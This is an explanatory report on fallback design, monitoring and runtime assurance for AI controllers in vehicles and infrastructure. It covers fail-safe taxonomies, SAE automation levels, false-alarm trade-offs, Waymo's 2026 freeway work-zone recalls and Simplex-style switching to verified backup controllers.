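# Human Oversight and Fail-Safe Design for AI Controllers in Transport and Infrastructure

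## What a fallback is and who or what can take over

An AI controller is software, at least partly learned from data, that decides how a vehicle or an infrastructure system acts. Such controllers drive taxis in several American cities, help crews run ships and aircraft, and advise or control parts of traffic networks and power grids. Any of them can fail or encounter a situation it cannot handle. The fallback is whatever then takes over, either another machine or a person, on board or remote. Each time a fallback has to act is called a demand.

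A large fleet can need its fallbacks often even if they are rarely needed on any single trip. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing to California's utilities regulator, reports more than 450,000 paid robotaxi trips a week with nobody at the wheel. At that rate, a fault that affects one trip in a million would occur about every two weeks.

Engineers learned much of what they know about fallbacks from older machines. Airliner autopilots, train protection systems, the monitors inside traffic-signal cabinets and the protective relays on power grids mostly follow hand-written rules. They are conventional automation rather than AI controllers, but engineers can study decades of their failures and recoveries, which robotaxis do not yet have. Robotaxis rely mainly on machine learning, and Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) describes the company's driving computer as "ML-primary". In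 ships, aircraft and grid control rooms, learned software is newer and usually works alongside conventional automation.

### One failure and five candidates

Suppose a driverless taxi is doing 72 km/h (45 mph) when its main computer fails. The car covers 20 metres every second. There is a passenger in the back and traffic behind. Five things could take over, at least in principle:

- A duplicate computer. Waymo compares its current hardware to two independent engines. Both normally run the full workload in parallel, and if one has a fault the other takes over.
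- A simpler controller. Waymo (2016) described an earlier design with a secondary computer whose only job was to monitor the main one and, if necessary, pull over or stop. It could allow for things like not stopping in the middle of an intersection. The general name is a backup controller: a simpler controller, which engineers have verified beforehand or which the system checks as it runs, that takes over from the AI controller.
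- An automatic stop. Waymo also lists independent collision-avoidance systems that can slow or stop the car if the primary system does not respond.
- A person inside. This taxi has none, since its passenger may not know how to drive. A privately owned car with a less capable system may depend on exactly this person.
- A person far away, who can help in two quite different ways. In remote assistance, the distant person answers questions or gives guidance while the software keeps control of the vehicle. In remote driving, the distant person steers, brakes and accelerates. Waymo uses remote assistance, and as Fox News pointed out, that is no help against a dead onboard computer, because there is nothing left in the car to act on the advice.

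A manufacturer can combine these fallbacks, as Waymo does. The combination gives less protection than it seems to if one event can disable several supposedly independent safeguards at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Loss of electrical power could cause one, so Waymo gives each critical driving system an independent power source.

### Fail-safe and fail-operational

A fail-safe system fails into a low-risk state, usually a stop or a shutdown. Ordinary cruise control can be fail-safe simply by switching itself off, because the driver is already steering and only has to take over the pedal.

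The same design would be dangerous in the taxi. With its computer off, the car rolls on at 20 metres per second and nobody steers. On a bend with a radius of 200 metres, a car that goes straight is about 1 metre off its line after one second and 4 metres off after two, which is more than the width of a typical lane. Firm braking at 5 m/s² takes four seconds to stop the car, so something that still works after the failure has to steer until then.

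Fail-operational design keeps a system working after a failure for at least long enough to reach a state of low risk. According to *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021), a vehicle needs this design whenever switching the system off does not immediately produce a safe state. The vehicle must reach a safe state within the "fault-tolerant time interval", after which the failure becomes critical.

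*A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) reviews the automotive literature, finds overlapping and sometimes contradictory definitions of fault tolerance regimes, and proposes its own. It considers two properties of a system under a particular combination of faults, *f*. The first is operability, *o(f)*, which is 1 if the system is in a safe state and still does its job, 0 if it is in a safe state but no longer does its job, and −1 otherwise. The second is whether the available performance, *p(f)*, reaches the nominal performance, *p₀*, expected of a system without faults.

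| Term | Condition |
|---|---|
| Fail-operational | *o(f)* = 1 and *p(f)* ≥ *p₀* |
| Fail-degraded | *o(f)* = 1 and *p(f)* < *p₀* |
| Fail-safe | *o(f)* = 0 |
| Fail-unsafe | *o(f)* = −1 |

Their worked example is a steering system with no mechanical link to the wheel, in which two electric motors, A and B, push the steering rack. If motor A develops a fault and a safety mechanism forces its torque to zero, motor A has failed safe. If motor B can then supply the whole torque range the car requires, the steering system is fail-operational. If B can supply only part of that range, but enough to drive safely, the system is fail-degraded. The label for the same shutdown therefore depends on whether it describes the motor or the steering system.

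By this standard, a car that can only reach the shoulder after a failure is not fail-operational. Several of the publications that Stolte and colleagues review use a more lenient definition, which requires only that a core function survive until the system reaches a defined state. The lenient sense matters first for the taxi, which has to get off the road safely but does not have to finish the trip. Waymo's descriptions fit both senses. It describes two computers that each run the full workload, which suggests the strict sense, and elsewhere a secondary computer that brings the vehicle to a safe stop, which fits the lenient one.

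Stolte and colleagues also point out that these labels apply to a system only for a given combination of faults, a qualification that tends to be missing from sales language. Automotive engineers regularly assume that only one fault occurs at a time. A car can be fail-operational for each fault they consider but fail-unsafe when two of those faults occur together.

### Where the system may drive, and where it stops

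Besides broken hardware, a demand can arise because the vehicle leaves its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions (such as roads, weather and speeds) for which its engineers designed the system. The ODD that California's Department of Motor Vehicles approved for Waymo in November 2025 covered freeways, city streets and rural roads, all speed limits, all hours, and all rain and fog. It excluded driverless operation on roads with widespread snow or ice. Waymo can narrow these limits for some or all of its cars at any time, and it told the regulator that it designs the system to be able to reach a "minimal risk condition" if a car meets conditions outside them.

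A minimal risk condition (MRC) is the stable, stopped state that a driver or a system brings a vehicle to when a trip cannot or should not continue. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2020), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, lists reasons for ending a trip this way, including a mechanical breakdown, a failure of the automated system, departure from the ODD, and a human driver who does not respond when asked to resume driving. The UN's first rules for driverless vehicles, covered in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), call this state a "mitigated risk condition" and require a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

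Stolte and colleagues note that "minimal risk" is the condition a vehicle's safety mechanisms actually produce, and that the remaining risk may still be higher than anyone would accept. One example is a car stopped in a fast lane just over a hill.

Some situations that call for a fallback never trigger it. Fox News mentions that Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because some of its cars, in Phoenix and around San Francisco, had driven into freeway work zones that were closed to traffic. The software mishandled a changed road while the onboard computers were still working. This looks like a silent failure, one that the system does not detect or report. A second computer that takes over only when the first reports a fault would not respond to it.

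### Who must take over at SAE Levels 2, 3 and 4

SAE International, an engineering association, sorts driving automation into six levels. ISO/SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) has the same text as the association's better-known J3016. From Level 3 up, it uses the term automated driving system (ADS) for the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task while switched on. Only the three middle levels matter much for fallbacks.

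| Level | What the system does | Who must take over |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | The driver, who has to watch the road throughout |
| 3 | Performs the whole driving task within its ODD | A "fallback-ready user", on request or after an evident vehicle failure |
| 4 | Performs the whole driving task within its ODD | The ADS itself, by reaching an MRC |

At Level 2 the person is still driving. In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, the safety researcher Koopman argues that safety depends entirely on whether that person can intervene effectively, which he calls "easier said than done". A Level 3 user does not have to look out for objects that the ADS might miss, but does have to respond in time to a takeover request, the signal by which the system asks a person to resume control. The user then decides whether and how to reach an MRC. If the user does not respond, the vehicle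 may still act, for example by stopping in its lane, but the standard treats that as mitigation of a failure. A Level 4 car with a steering wheel can also ask somebody to drive. According to *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language explanation of the standard, the person must respond at Level 3 to maintain safety, but at Level 4 only to reach the destination.

The levels assign duties whether or not people carry them out, so a driver who ignores the road is still the driver under the standard. The numbers also do not measure quality. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) points out that J3016 describes the levels as "nominal rather than ordinal", yet almost everybody treats them as a ranking. The paper also cites a survey by Harms and colleagues in which 92% of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car, before any Level 3 car had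 reached the European market. Drivers who believe this may not know that they are the fallback.

The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith described a deeper problem with the border between Levels 3 and 4 in an essay for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society. If an MRC is simply the best state a given ADS can reach in the circumstances, then a system that can only stop in its own lane always reaches its MRC. It therefore counts as Level 4, and Level 3 ceases to exist. Yet a system that stops in its lane when the driver does not respond has long been the textbook example of Level 3.

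To address this, Smith distinguishes the *attainable* MRC, which this ADS can achieve, from the *expected* MRC, which a working ADS should achieve given the rest of the vehicle and the road. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, the car may be physically unable to reach the shoulder, and a stop in the lane satisfies both. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, a stop in the lane may again be the best the ADS can do, but a working ADS could still have driven the car to the shoulder, so the ADS has failed, even if nobody is to blame. Smith concedes that it is hard to tell whether some parts, such as a brake actuator, belong to the ADS or to the rest of the vehicle. The distinction still seems worthwhile, because without it a manufacturer could meet the definition more easily by installing worse sensors.

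### Approving, supervising, and being on call

The SAE levels apply only to road vehicles. For infrastructure, *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) classifies systems by what the human does. A person *in the loop* approves each high-impact action before the system carries it out. The paper recommends this for decisions such as how to restore service after an outage. A person *on the loop* supervises a system that acts by itself, and can interrupt or override it. A Level 2 driver is roughly in this position.

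The Level 3 user and Waymo's remote agents are on call, rather than approvers or supervisors, because they do not watch continuously and join when the system asks. The three roles differ in what happens when the person does nothing. If an approver does nothing, the action does not happen, which is fine wherever waiting is safe. If a supervisor does nothing, the system carries on, whether or not it is right. The person on call may never learn that there was anything to do, because the system sends a request only if it detects a problem with its own operation. Someone on call therefore mostly cannot catch a silent failure, which a supervisor can, at least in principle.

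Some tasks allow none of the three. Sharma and Pursiainen assign millisecond-level load balancing on power grids to full automation with built-in safeguards, because people are physically too slow. The EU's AI Act requires that people can oversee high-risk infrastructure systems, but it does not forbid such automation. Humans can still set the goals and limits in advance, which Sharma and Pursiainen call "human in command".

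### The four steps of every fallback

Whether the fallback is a chip or a person, it has to detect the problem, transfer control, reach a safer state and recover. A failure at any step can make the whole sequence fail. As a hypothetical example, if each step succeeds 99% of the time, given that the earlier ones succeeded, the whole sequence succeeds about 96% of the time (0.99⁴ ≈ 0.961).

A failure is easy to notice when a computer stops responding, but hard to notice when it keeps sending plausible but wrong commands. One answer is runtime assurance, which means checking a controller while it runs and overriding it before it breaks a safety limit. In *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that designers mainly react to internal faults, following the pattern "if sensor failure is detected, activate the backup system". Under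 that rule, the backup starts only if the failure is detected. Designers increasingly plan ahead for the behaviour of other road users, keeping several responses open until it is clear which one the car needs.

*Transferring control* takes more than starting the backup. In the taxi, the second computer needs current information about the road and command of the steering and brakes, and the failed computer must stop sending commands. A person taking over also needs time to understand the situation.

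*Reaching a safer state* usually means performing a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM), the movement that brings the vehicle to its minimal risk condition. The backup may have to do this with much poorer information than the main system had. Stolte and colleagues describe a design from the German research project UNICAR*agil* that partly avoids this problem. Before anything goes wrong, the main driving software produces an emergency path and a maximum speed profile alongside the normal driving path, and passes them to a separate emergency-stop system called Safe Halt.

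*Recovery* starts once the car has stopped. It may be blocking a lane, its passenger may want to get out, and the original fault is still there. Some authors reviewed by Stolte and colleagues insist that a fail-safe system should stay in its safe state until someone takes a further step, such as an external reset. After a computer failure, remote staff can also help again at this stage. Waymo's support staff, for example, can talk to the passenger, send roadside assistance and arrange a replacement car.

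## Detecting that the AI should no longer be in control

A backup computer or remote operator can take over only after something triggers the handover. The trigger is usually a monitor, which is a program or circuit that measures some property of the AI controller, its hardware or the road, and raises an alarm when the measurement crosses a threshold. In a silent failure, no alarm goes off and the AI controller's status reports look normal, so it keeps driving and the fallbacks stay idle unless a driver watching the road happens to notice in time.

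Even an excellent fallback cannot help when the monitors miss a failure. If the monitors catch a share *c* of dangerous situations and the fallback then succeeds with probability *r*, the share left unprotected is 1 − *cr*. With *c* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.999, that share is 10.1%. Making the fallback fail a tenth as often lowers it only to 10.0%, while raising *c* to 0.99 instead lowers it to 1.1%.

An alarm also has to lead to a strong enough response. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo told NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, that on faster roads its cars "may slow but not stop" after detecting a lane that might be flooded too deeply to cross. This was not a silent failure, because the software detected the hazard, but its response was too weak.

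### What each monitor measures and misses

Hardware self-tests are the oldest kind of monitor. A typical one is the watchdog, a separate timer that the main computer must reset every fraction of a second. If the computer freezes, the timer runs out and raises the alarm. Other self-tests look for corrupted memory, abnormal voltages or overheating. Engineers test them by fault injection, in which they cut a wire, flip bits in memory or freeze a program, then measure what percentage of the faults the self-tests catch and how quickly. The result covers only the faults they thought to inject. Self-tests also miss bad decisions by healthy hardware, because a computer that is steering into a closed lane can still reset its watchdog on time.

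Cross-checks compare sensors that measure the same thing in different ways. Suppose a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and a radar both measure the gap to the car ahead, with random errors whose standard deviations are 0.1 m and 0.3 m. The difference between the two readings then has a standard deviation of about 0.32 m (√(0.1² + 0.3²)). An alarm set at three standard deviations goes off when the readings differ by 0.95 m. If the errors follow a normal distribution, healthy sensors differ by that much on 0.27% of checks, which at ten checks a second means about 1.6 false alarms a minute. Setting the alarm at five standard deviations reduces this to about one false alarm in 48 hours of driving, but the readings then have to differ by 1.6 m to trigger it. Real sensors tend to produce extreme errors more often than the normal distribution predicts, so the trade-off is probably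 worse in practice.

Engineers can test a cross-check between sensors by replaying recorded drives with artificial errors added to one sensor. The check works less well when fog or heavy rain degrades several sensors together, and a disagreement between two sensors does not show which one is wrong. It also cannot detect when the software misinterprets a scene that every sensor measured correctly.

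A check of the operational design domain (ODD) compares the car's current conditions with the limits its engineers set. Location and speed are easy to compare, but weather is harder because the software may have to infer the depth of a puddle or the grip of the road from indirect evidence. To test the check, engineers drive or simulate trips across each limit and see whether the alarm comes early enough to act on. The check misses any condition the limits leave out. For example, California's approval for Waymo in November 2025 covered freeways at all hours and all speed limits, so a monitor that looked only at road type, time and speed would not flag a freeway with half its lanes coned off. A stored map does not solve this by itself, because a road crew can make it outdated overnight.

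Confidence estimates come from the learned software. A neural network that classifies an object also produces a score, and the monitor raises an alarm if the score is too low. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, the software treats another car's move into its lane as settled once the estimated probability passes 0.95. They add that any response based on this inference is only as good as the estimate's calibration. If the scores are well calibrated, about 950 of every 1,000 judgements made with 95% confidence will be correct. Engineers test this by comparing scores with outcomes on data they kept out of training. Because the result is an average, a network tested on 100,000 ordinary scenes and one closed ramp can be confidently wrong about the ramp and still look almost perfectly calibrated.

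Out-of-distribution detectors estimate whether an input resembles the training data. One method records the internal activity that training images produce in a network and measures how far a new image's activity lies from it. Another trains several networks separately and treats disagreement among them as a sign of unfamiliarity. In a typical test, researchers leave one kind of scene, such as snow, out of the training data and count how many snow images the detector flags at a threshold that also flags 5% of ordinary images. That false-alarm rate is convenient for comparing detectors but useless on the road, where a system processing ten images a second would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average. A good score on snow also does not guarantee a good score on floods. The detector can also miss new arrangements of familiar things, such as a road closure that combines common cones,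 signs and lane markings in a way the training data does not include.

Zheng and colleagues reviewed the field in 2026 and found that designers typically handle physical hazards with formal guarantees, but rely heavily on empirical testing for unfamiliar inputs and for mistakes about what a scene means. Their own framework covers only "known unknowns", events whose form the designers know in advance even if they do not know when one will occur. This includes sensor failures but not situations that nobody thought of.

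*Ensuring Safe Physical AI in Urban Mobility via Hazard-Informed Synthesized Envelopes* (Odinokov and Yavorskiy, 2026) proposes training a model to estimate how close a vehicle is to breaking a safety limit. The model would be trained on artificial scenarios, ranging from comfortable to nearly unsafe, generated around hazards that engineers have listed. As the estimated margin shrinks, the vehicle would slow down, leave more space or choose another path, and below some threshold it would hand control to a verified fallback controller. The approach is appealing because it would give warning before an emergency. Odinokov and Yavorskiy, who work for SafePi.ai, also want the handover to cover "previously unseen traffic scenarios", but it is unclear why a model trained on listed hazards would estimate the margin correctly for an unlisted one. They are still building a proof of concept and report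 no test results.

An AI controller can respond to some dangers without recognising them. If a parked truck hides a crosswalk, the software can detect that its view is blocked, even though it cannot detect whether a pedestrian is behind the truck. In Zheng and colleagues' framework, the blocked view alone shrinks the set of positions and speeds that count as safe, so the car slows before anyone appears. Switching rules computed from physics, such as whether the car can still stop within the visible space, work in a similar way. Losing sight of something important can matter as much as never having seen it. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes a collision in which a Waymo followed an officer's directions and the officer was then temporarily obstructed.

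### The false-alarm problem

Because dangerous situations are rare, even an accurate monitor can be wrong most of the times it goes off. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of dangerous departures from normal driving and wrongly goes off on 0.1% of all other checks, and that one check in 100,000 coincides with a real departure. Over 100,000 checks, the monitor produces on average 0.99 true alarms and 99,999 × 0.001 ≈ 100 false ones. The probability that an alarm is real is therefore 0.99 / (0.99 + 100), or just under 1%.

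At ten checks a second, a car makes 100,000 checks in less than three hours and raises a false alarm about every 100 seconds. If it stopped each time, it would be useless as a taxi, and the stops themselves would be dangerous on a freeway.

Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but the monitor would also miss more dangerous situations. How many more depends on how well its score separates danger from normal driving. The table below is based on two assumed normal distributions of the score, one for danger and one for normal driving, with the same spread and with averages 5.4 standard deviations apart. The first row reproduces the monitor above.

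| Threshold (standard deviations above the normal average) | False alarms per 100,000 checks | Real departures caught |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 100 | 99% |
| 3.7 | 10 | 96% |
| 4.3 | 1 | 88% |
| 4.8 | 0.1 | 75% |

Reducing false alarms to one per real departure means missing about 12 departures in 100 instead of 1, and every extra miss is a silent failure. Designers probably have an incentive to accept this trade-off, because passengers complain about a car that keeps stopping unnecessarily, while a missed departure often ends without a crash and may go unnoticed.

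Designers can ease the trade-off between false alarms and missed departures by having the monitor require two alarms in a row. If successive errors were independent, this would cut false alarms from one in a thousand checks to one in a million and still catch 98% of departures. The actual reduction is smaller, because an odd shadow that causes one false alarm is usually still there a tenth of a second later. Waiting also delays the response, and a car at 105 km/h (65 mph) travels about 15 metres in half a second. Designers can also match the response to the strength of the evidence, so that a weak alarm slows the car or brings in a remote assistant and only a strong one stops it. This makes false alarms less disruptive, but a car can then respond mildly to something that called for a stop, as Waymo's did on flooded roads.

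### Waymo's freeway work zones

Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. Its trouble with work zones the following spring is unusually well documented because the company had to report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. According to NHTSA's amended *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted on 2 July, the first event under review happened in Phoenix on 11 April 2026, and five more happened there on 19 April. Each time, a car drove past ramp closure signs into a planned freeway work zone. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began meeting on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until the company had put operational measures in place.

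On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. The committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again, this time until Waymo could identify and address the root causes. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the May incidents, told CBS News that there were construction signs, lights and police, and that the car "sped up" (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*).

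On 8 June, Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall 3,871 vehicles, all those with the company's fifth-generation driving system that could use freeways without a driver. The recall was a software update meant to recognise work zones better, give them more weight relative to other freeway hazards, and slow the car if it might already be inside one. Waymo began installing the update on 16 June, started returning to freeways on 25 June, and had updated every affected car capable of driverless operation by 29 June. It also changed its operations to identify planned closures in advance and to make more remote assistance available to a car that entered one.

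The incursions resumed in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. It briefly drove onto the shoulder, and footage described in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) shows an officer swerving in front of it to slow it down.

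Also on 6 November, Waymo narrowed the conditions in which its cars could operate, to reduce their exposure to closed freeway lanes. Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes closed off with cones, according to Boursorama's *Waymo explique que ce rappel fait suite à 11 nouveaux incidents*, a French version of a Reuters story.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". A DMV spokesperson told KQED, in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, that the latest incidents came after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the 18 May incidents. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reported that Waymo stopped commercial freeway rides in its other markets the same day. On 19 November,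 Waymo filed another recall for closed lanes, covering 4,488 vehicles. Eleven days later, it was still keeping the cars off freeways while it worked on a permanent fix.

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn's closed-lane events and says its crash record is much better than that of human drivers. The events were also rare. At about half a million trips a week, eight incidents in 37 days is roughly one per 330,000 trips, though the rate per freeway trip must be higher because many trips never use a freeway. When events are this rare, even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. The events often came in quick succession, however. Five cars made the same kind of mistake in Phoenix on one day and seven did in the Bay Area on another, as one would expect when cars share software and encounter the same closures.

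### Did the cars recognise the closures?

Waymo wrote in the recall report that its cars in Phoenix "did not recognize and drove past ramp closure signs". It did not explain why. The cameras may have failed to pick up the signs, or the software may have misjudged what they meant.

The account of the Bay Area incidents is much less definite. Waymo wrote that the system wrongly put avoiding other freeway hazards first "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. That wording leaves open whether the cars never recognised the zone or recognised it and entered anyway to avoid something else, and the cause may have differed among the seven cars. NHTSA's original version of the report, dated 17 June, has the same wording, and both versions leave the form's field for the cause blank. The June software update changed both recognition and priorities, so it does not show which was at fault. CBS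 News wrote that the software "repeatedly failed to recognize" ramp closures and construction zones in Arizona and California, which is a more definite claim than Waymo made to the regulator about California.

Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, describes the autumn incidents by quoting the phrase "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. He attributes the phrase to the California DMV but links to the November recall report. "Improperly recognizing" could mean that a car failed to detect the cones, or that it detected them but misjudged which lane they closed.

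The repair depends on which failure occurred. A car that does not recognise a closure needs better perception, or a monitor that can detect the mistake independently. If the car recognises the closure but drives in anyway, the fault is in the rule that decides what to do next, and a better detector would not help. Only the failure to recognise the closure is a silent failure in the strict sense. The spring recall report does not mention whether any onboard monitor raised an alarm during the incursions, or whether any car asked for remote assistance before entering a closed lane.

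In *Waymo Issued California's First Permit to Test Driverless Cars on Public Roads* (2018), Stumpf described the company's fail-safe logic, in which the car stops safely and contacts support staff if the software meets a condition it cannot understand. This works only if the software recognizes that it has met such a condition. If it mistakes a closed lane for an open one, the error won't trigger the fail-safe.

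The spring report mentions no fault in the cars' second computer, their collision-avoidance systems or the remote support. The cars still drove into the work zones, and a fallback gives no protection if it is never triggered. Waymo's committee, and later the DMV, used a different fallback, taking the whole fleet off the freeway, but only after cars had driven into work zones. The DMV told CBS News that, to lift its ban, it wants evidence that the cars can both detect work zones and emergency vehicles and respond to them (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

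## Switching to a simpler backup controller

The alarm thresholds in the previous section came from statistics. Runtime assurance can take its threshold from physics instead. Engineers work out the last moment at which a backup controller could still keep the vehicle safe, and the system switches just before then. The best-known design for this is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s and has three parts:

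- A high-performance controller runs the vehicle nearly all the time. It can be a neural network that nobody has verified.
- A verified backup controller does a simpler job, such as braking to a stop.
- A decision module examines each command from the high-performance controller before the vehicle carries it out, and switches to the backup if the command is too dangerous.

*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) compares a system with a simpler backup controller to a driving instructor's car with dual controls, where the student drives as long as the instructor can still step in.

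The advantage of this design is that engineers only have to verify the backup and the decision module. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) point out that this proof gets no harder as the AI controller grows and remains valid when the AI controller changes, which is useful when a manufacturer keeps retraining its software. They also warn that engineers still need some confidence in the AI controller even with this method.

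### The recoverable set

A vehicle can be within every safety limit when a crash is already unavoidable. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 mph toward a wall two feet away. It hasn't hit the wall yet, but no controller can stop it in time. The decision module must therefore use the recoverable set, which contains only the states from which the backup controller can still keep the system safe.

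Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define this as the largest set *R* that contains no unsafe state and that the system never leaves while the backup is in control. Write *s* for the current state, *β(s)* for the backup's command in that state, and *f(s, a)* for the state one time step after a command *a*. Whenever *s* is in *R*, *f(s, β(s))* must be in *R* too. The switching rule is then:

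- If *f(s, a)* is in *R*, carry out the AI controller's command *a*.
- Otherwise, carry out *β(s)*.

The module tests the state that a command would lead to, so it switches while the vehicle is still in *R* and the backup can still keep it there. Each step ends in *R* whichever controller acts, so a vehicle that starts in *R* stays in it. The proof consists of little more than this argument and assumes nothing about the AI controller.

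The backup also has to bring the vehicle to a state it can remain in. A car's backup can stop the car, but a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in midair, so its backup might fly to a clear area and circle.

### When a braking car has to switch

Suppose a car is doing 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, and its backup can only brake. Braking starts after a delay of 0.3 seconds and then slows the car by 6 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. The stopping distance is

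20 × 0.3 + 20² / (2 × 6) = 6 + 33.3 = 39.3 m.

The car's state is recoverable if the obstacle is at least that far away. If the module checks ten times a second, the car covers another 2 metres before the next check, so the module has to switch once the gap falls below 41.3 metres. The switching point also depends on the command the AI controller proposes. If the command is to accelerate at 2 m/s², the car will be moving slightly faster a tenth of a second later, so the module has to reject the command at any gap below 42.1 metres.

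On a slippery road, where it can brake at only 3 m/s², the same car needs 6 + 66.7 = 72.7 metres to stop. If its backup takes over at 39.3 metres, the car hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s (51 km/h). This happens without any component failing, because the module calculated correctly but used the wrong figure for grip.

Engineers could set the switch permanently for slippery roads, but on a dry road the backup would then take control 33 metres earlier than necessary. Alternatively, the vehicle could slow to about 14.5 m/s (52 km/h) on slippery roads so that it can stop within 39.3 metres.

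### Finding the set by simulation

A formula gives the recoverable set for braking in a straight line, but for most backups engineers have to compute it. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) did this in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* for a delivery robot that has to stay within 1 metre of a planned path along a pavement. Their backup is a conventional path-following program limited to 0.5 m/s. They simulated it from 11,907 starting states on each of 100 random paths, about 1.19 million runs. Within the region where the backup reliably brought the robot back to the path, the largest deviation was 0.681 metres. The robot can move 0.05 metres between checks, so they tightened the limit to 0.631 metres.

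They then paired the backup with a learned controller whose training they had deliberately cut short. On a simulated track with square corners, this controller alone strayed up to 2.75 metres from the path. With the Simplex switch, the maximum was 0.94 metres, which is within the 1-metre requirement. It was still well above the 0.681 metres from the analysis because the sharp corners created worse situations than any in the 1.19 million runs.

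The results for the fully trained controller support the architecture less strongly. The controller alone averaged 0.730 m/s on the square track and strayed up to 1.375 metres from the path, so it needed a backup too. With the backup, it averaged 0.492 m/s. The backup by itself averaged 0.490 m/s and stayed closer to the path, so the AI controller added almost nothing on this track. On a gently curving track, the module hardly needed to switch and the robot lost no speed.

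### Handing control back and retraining

Part of the lost speed comes from how long the backup keeps control. Jäger and colleagues make their robot wait 12.45 seconds before switching back, which is the longest any run in the recoverable region took to settle. Rapid switching between two controllers can make a robot unstable even if each controller is stable by itself. In the original Simplex design, the AI controller stayed off until someone re-enabled it.

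Phan and colleagues instead return control to the AI controller once the vehicle is well inside the recoverable set. They tested this on a simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 m/s. At that speed, the backup takes over if the next step would leave less than 0.41 metres to an obstacle, and the AI controller regains control only at 0.81 metres. The gap between the thresholds prevents constant switching.

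The Neural Simplex design also retrains the AI controller while the backup drives. The AI controller keeps proposing commands, but the rover does not carry them out. Instead, a simulation works out where each command would have led, and the training algorithm penalises those that would have left the recoverable set. The rover switched to its backup in 456 of 10,000 runs, which allowed about 71,000 training updates. The researchers then tested the controller without a backup from 1,000 starting points. Retraining reduced the number of runs in which it proposed an unrecoverable command from 100 to 8, and raised the number that reached the target from 865 to 970. Ordinary training helped less, even with 3 million extra samples. The obstacles stood in the same places throughout, so some of the improvement may be specific to that course.

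A separate pole-balancing experiment suggests that the penalty is important. In one version, the researchers replaced each unsafe command with a safe one during training and taught the controller only from the replacement. These controllers proposed an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs, while controllers that received a penalty for the original command proposed none. It seems that a safety mechanism can prevent a controller from learning from its mistakes.

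### Checking the backup's plan as it runs

Verifying a backup beforehand is difficult if the backup is itself a neural network or a complicated planner. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove this requirement by checking individual plans as the system runs. At each step:

1. The AI controller proposes a command.
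2. The backup controller produces a complete plan that starts with this command and ends in a state the vehicle can keep up indefinitely, such as standing at the side of the road.
3. The decision module simulates the plan. If it is safe throughout, the module stores it and the vehicle carries out the first command.
4. If the plan is unsafe or arrives too late, the vehicle carries out the next command of the last plan that passed.

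The vehicle therefore always has a checked plan in reserve. Mehmood and colleagues prove that the vehicle stays safe whatever the two controllers output, as long as it starts with a safe plan and the module accepts only plans that really are safe. A module that rejected every new plan would meet the condition on the module, so they also prove that if the backup and the module are ideal, an AI controller that proposes only recoverable commands keeps full control.

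In a simulation of seven robots crossing a circle, the backup at one point proposed paths that would intersect. The module rejected that plan and used the one it had stored a step earlier to steer the robots to safety.

A harder test used simulated F-16 fighters, each heading for the opposite side of a circle. The backup consisted of neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, which was designed mainly for encounters between two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them come within 175 feet (53 metres) of each other. Black-Box Simplex was set to keep them at least 1,500 feet apart, and their closest approach was 1,602 feet. With four aircraft, both methods were safe, but the networks alone forced much larger detours. Fifteen aircraft got across with a closest approach of 1,500.5 feet, in a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had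 programmed. That half-foot margin is enough in a simulation, where the module can predict the aircraft's behaviour almost perfectly, but real aircraft would need a larger one.

### Allowing for many possible futures

Reachability analysis calculates a region that contains every trajectory the vehicle could follow if errors in the model and measurements stay within stated limits, whereas simulating a plan once predicts a single trajectory. Until recently, reachability analysis was usually too slow to run on board.

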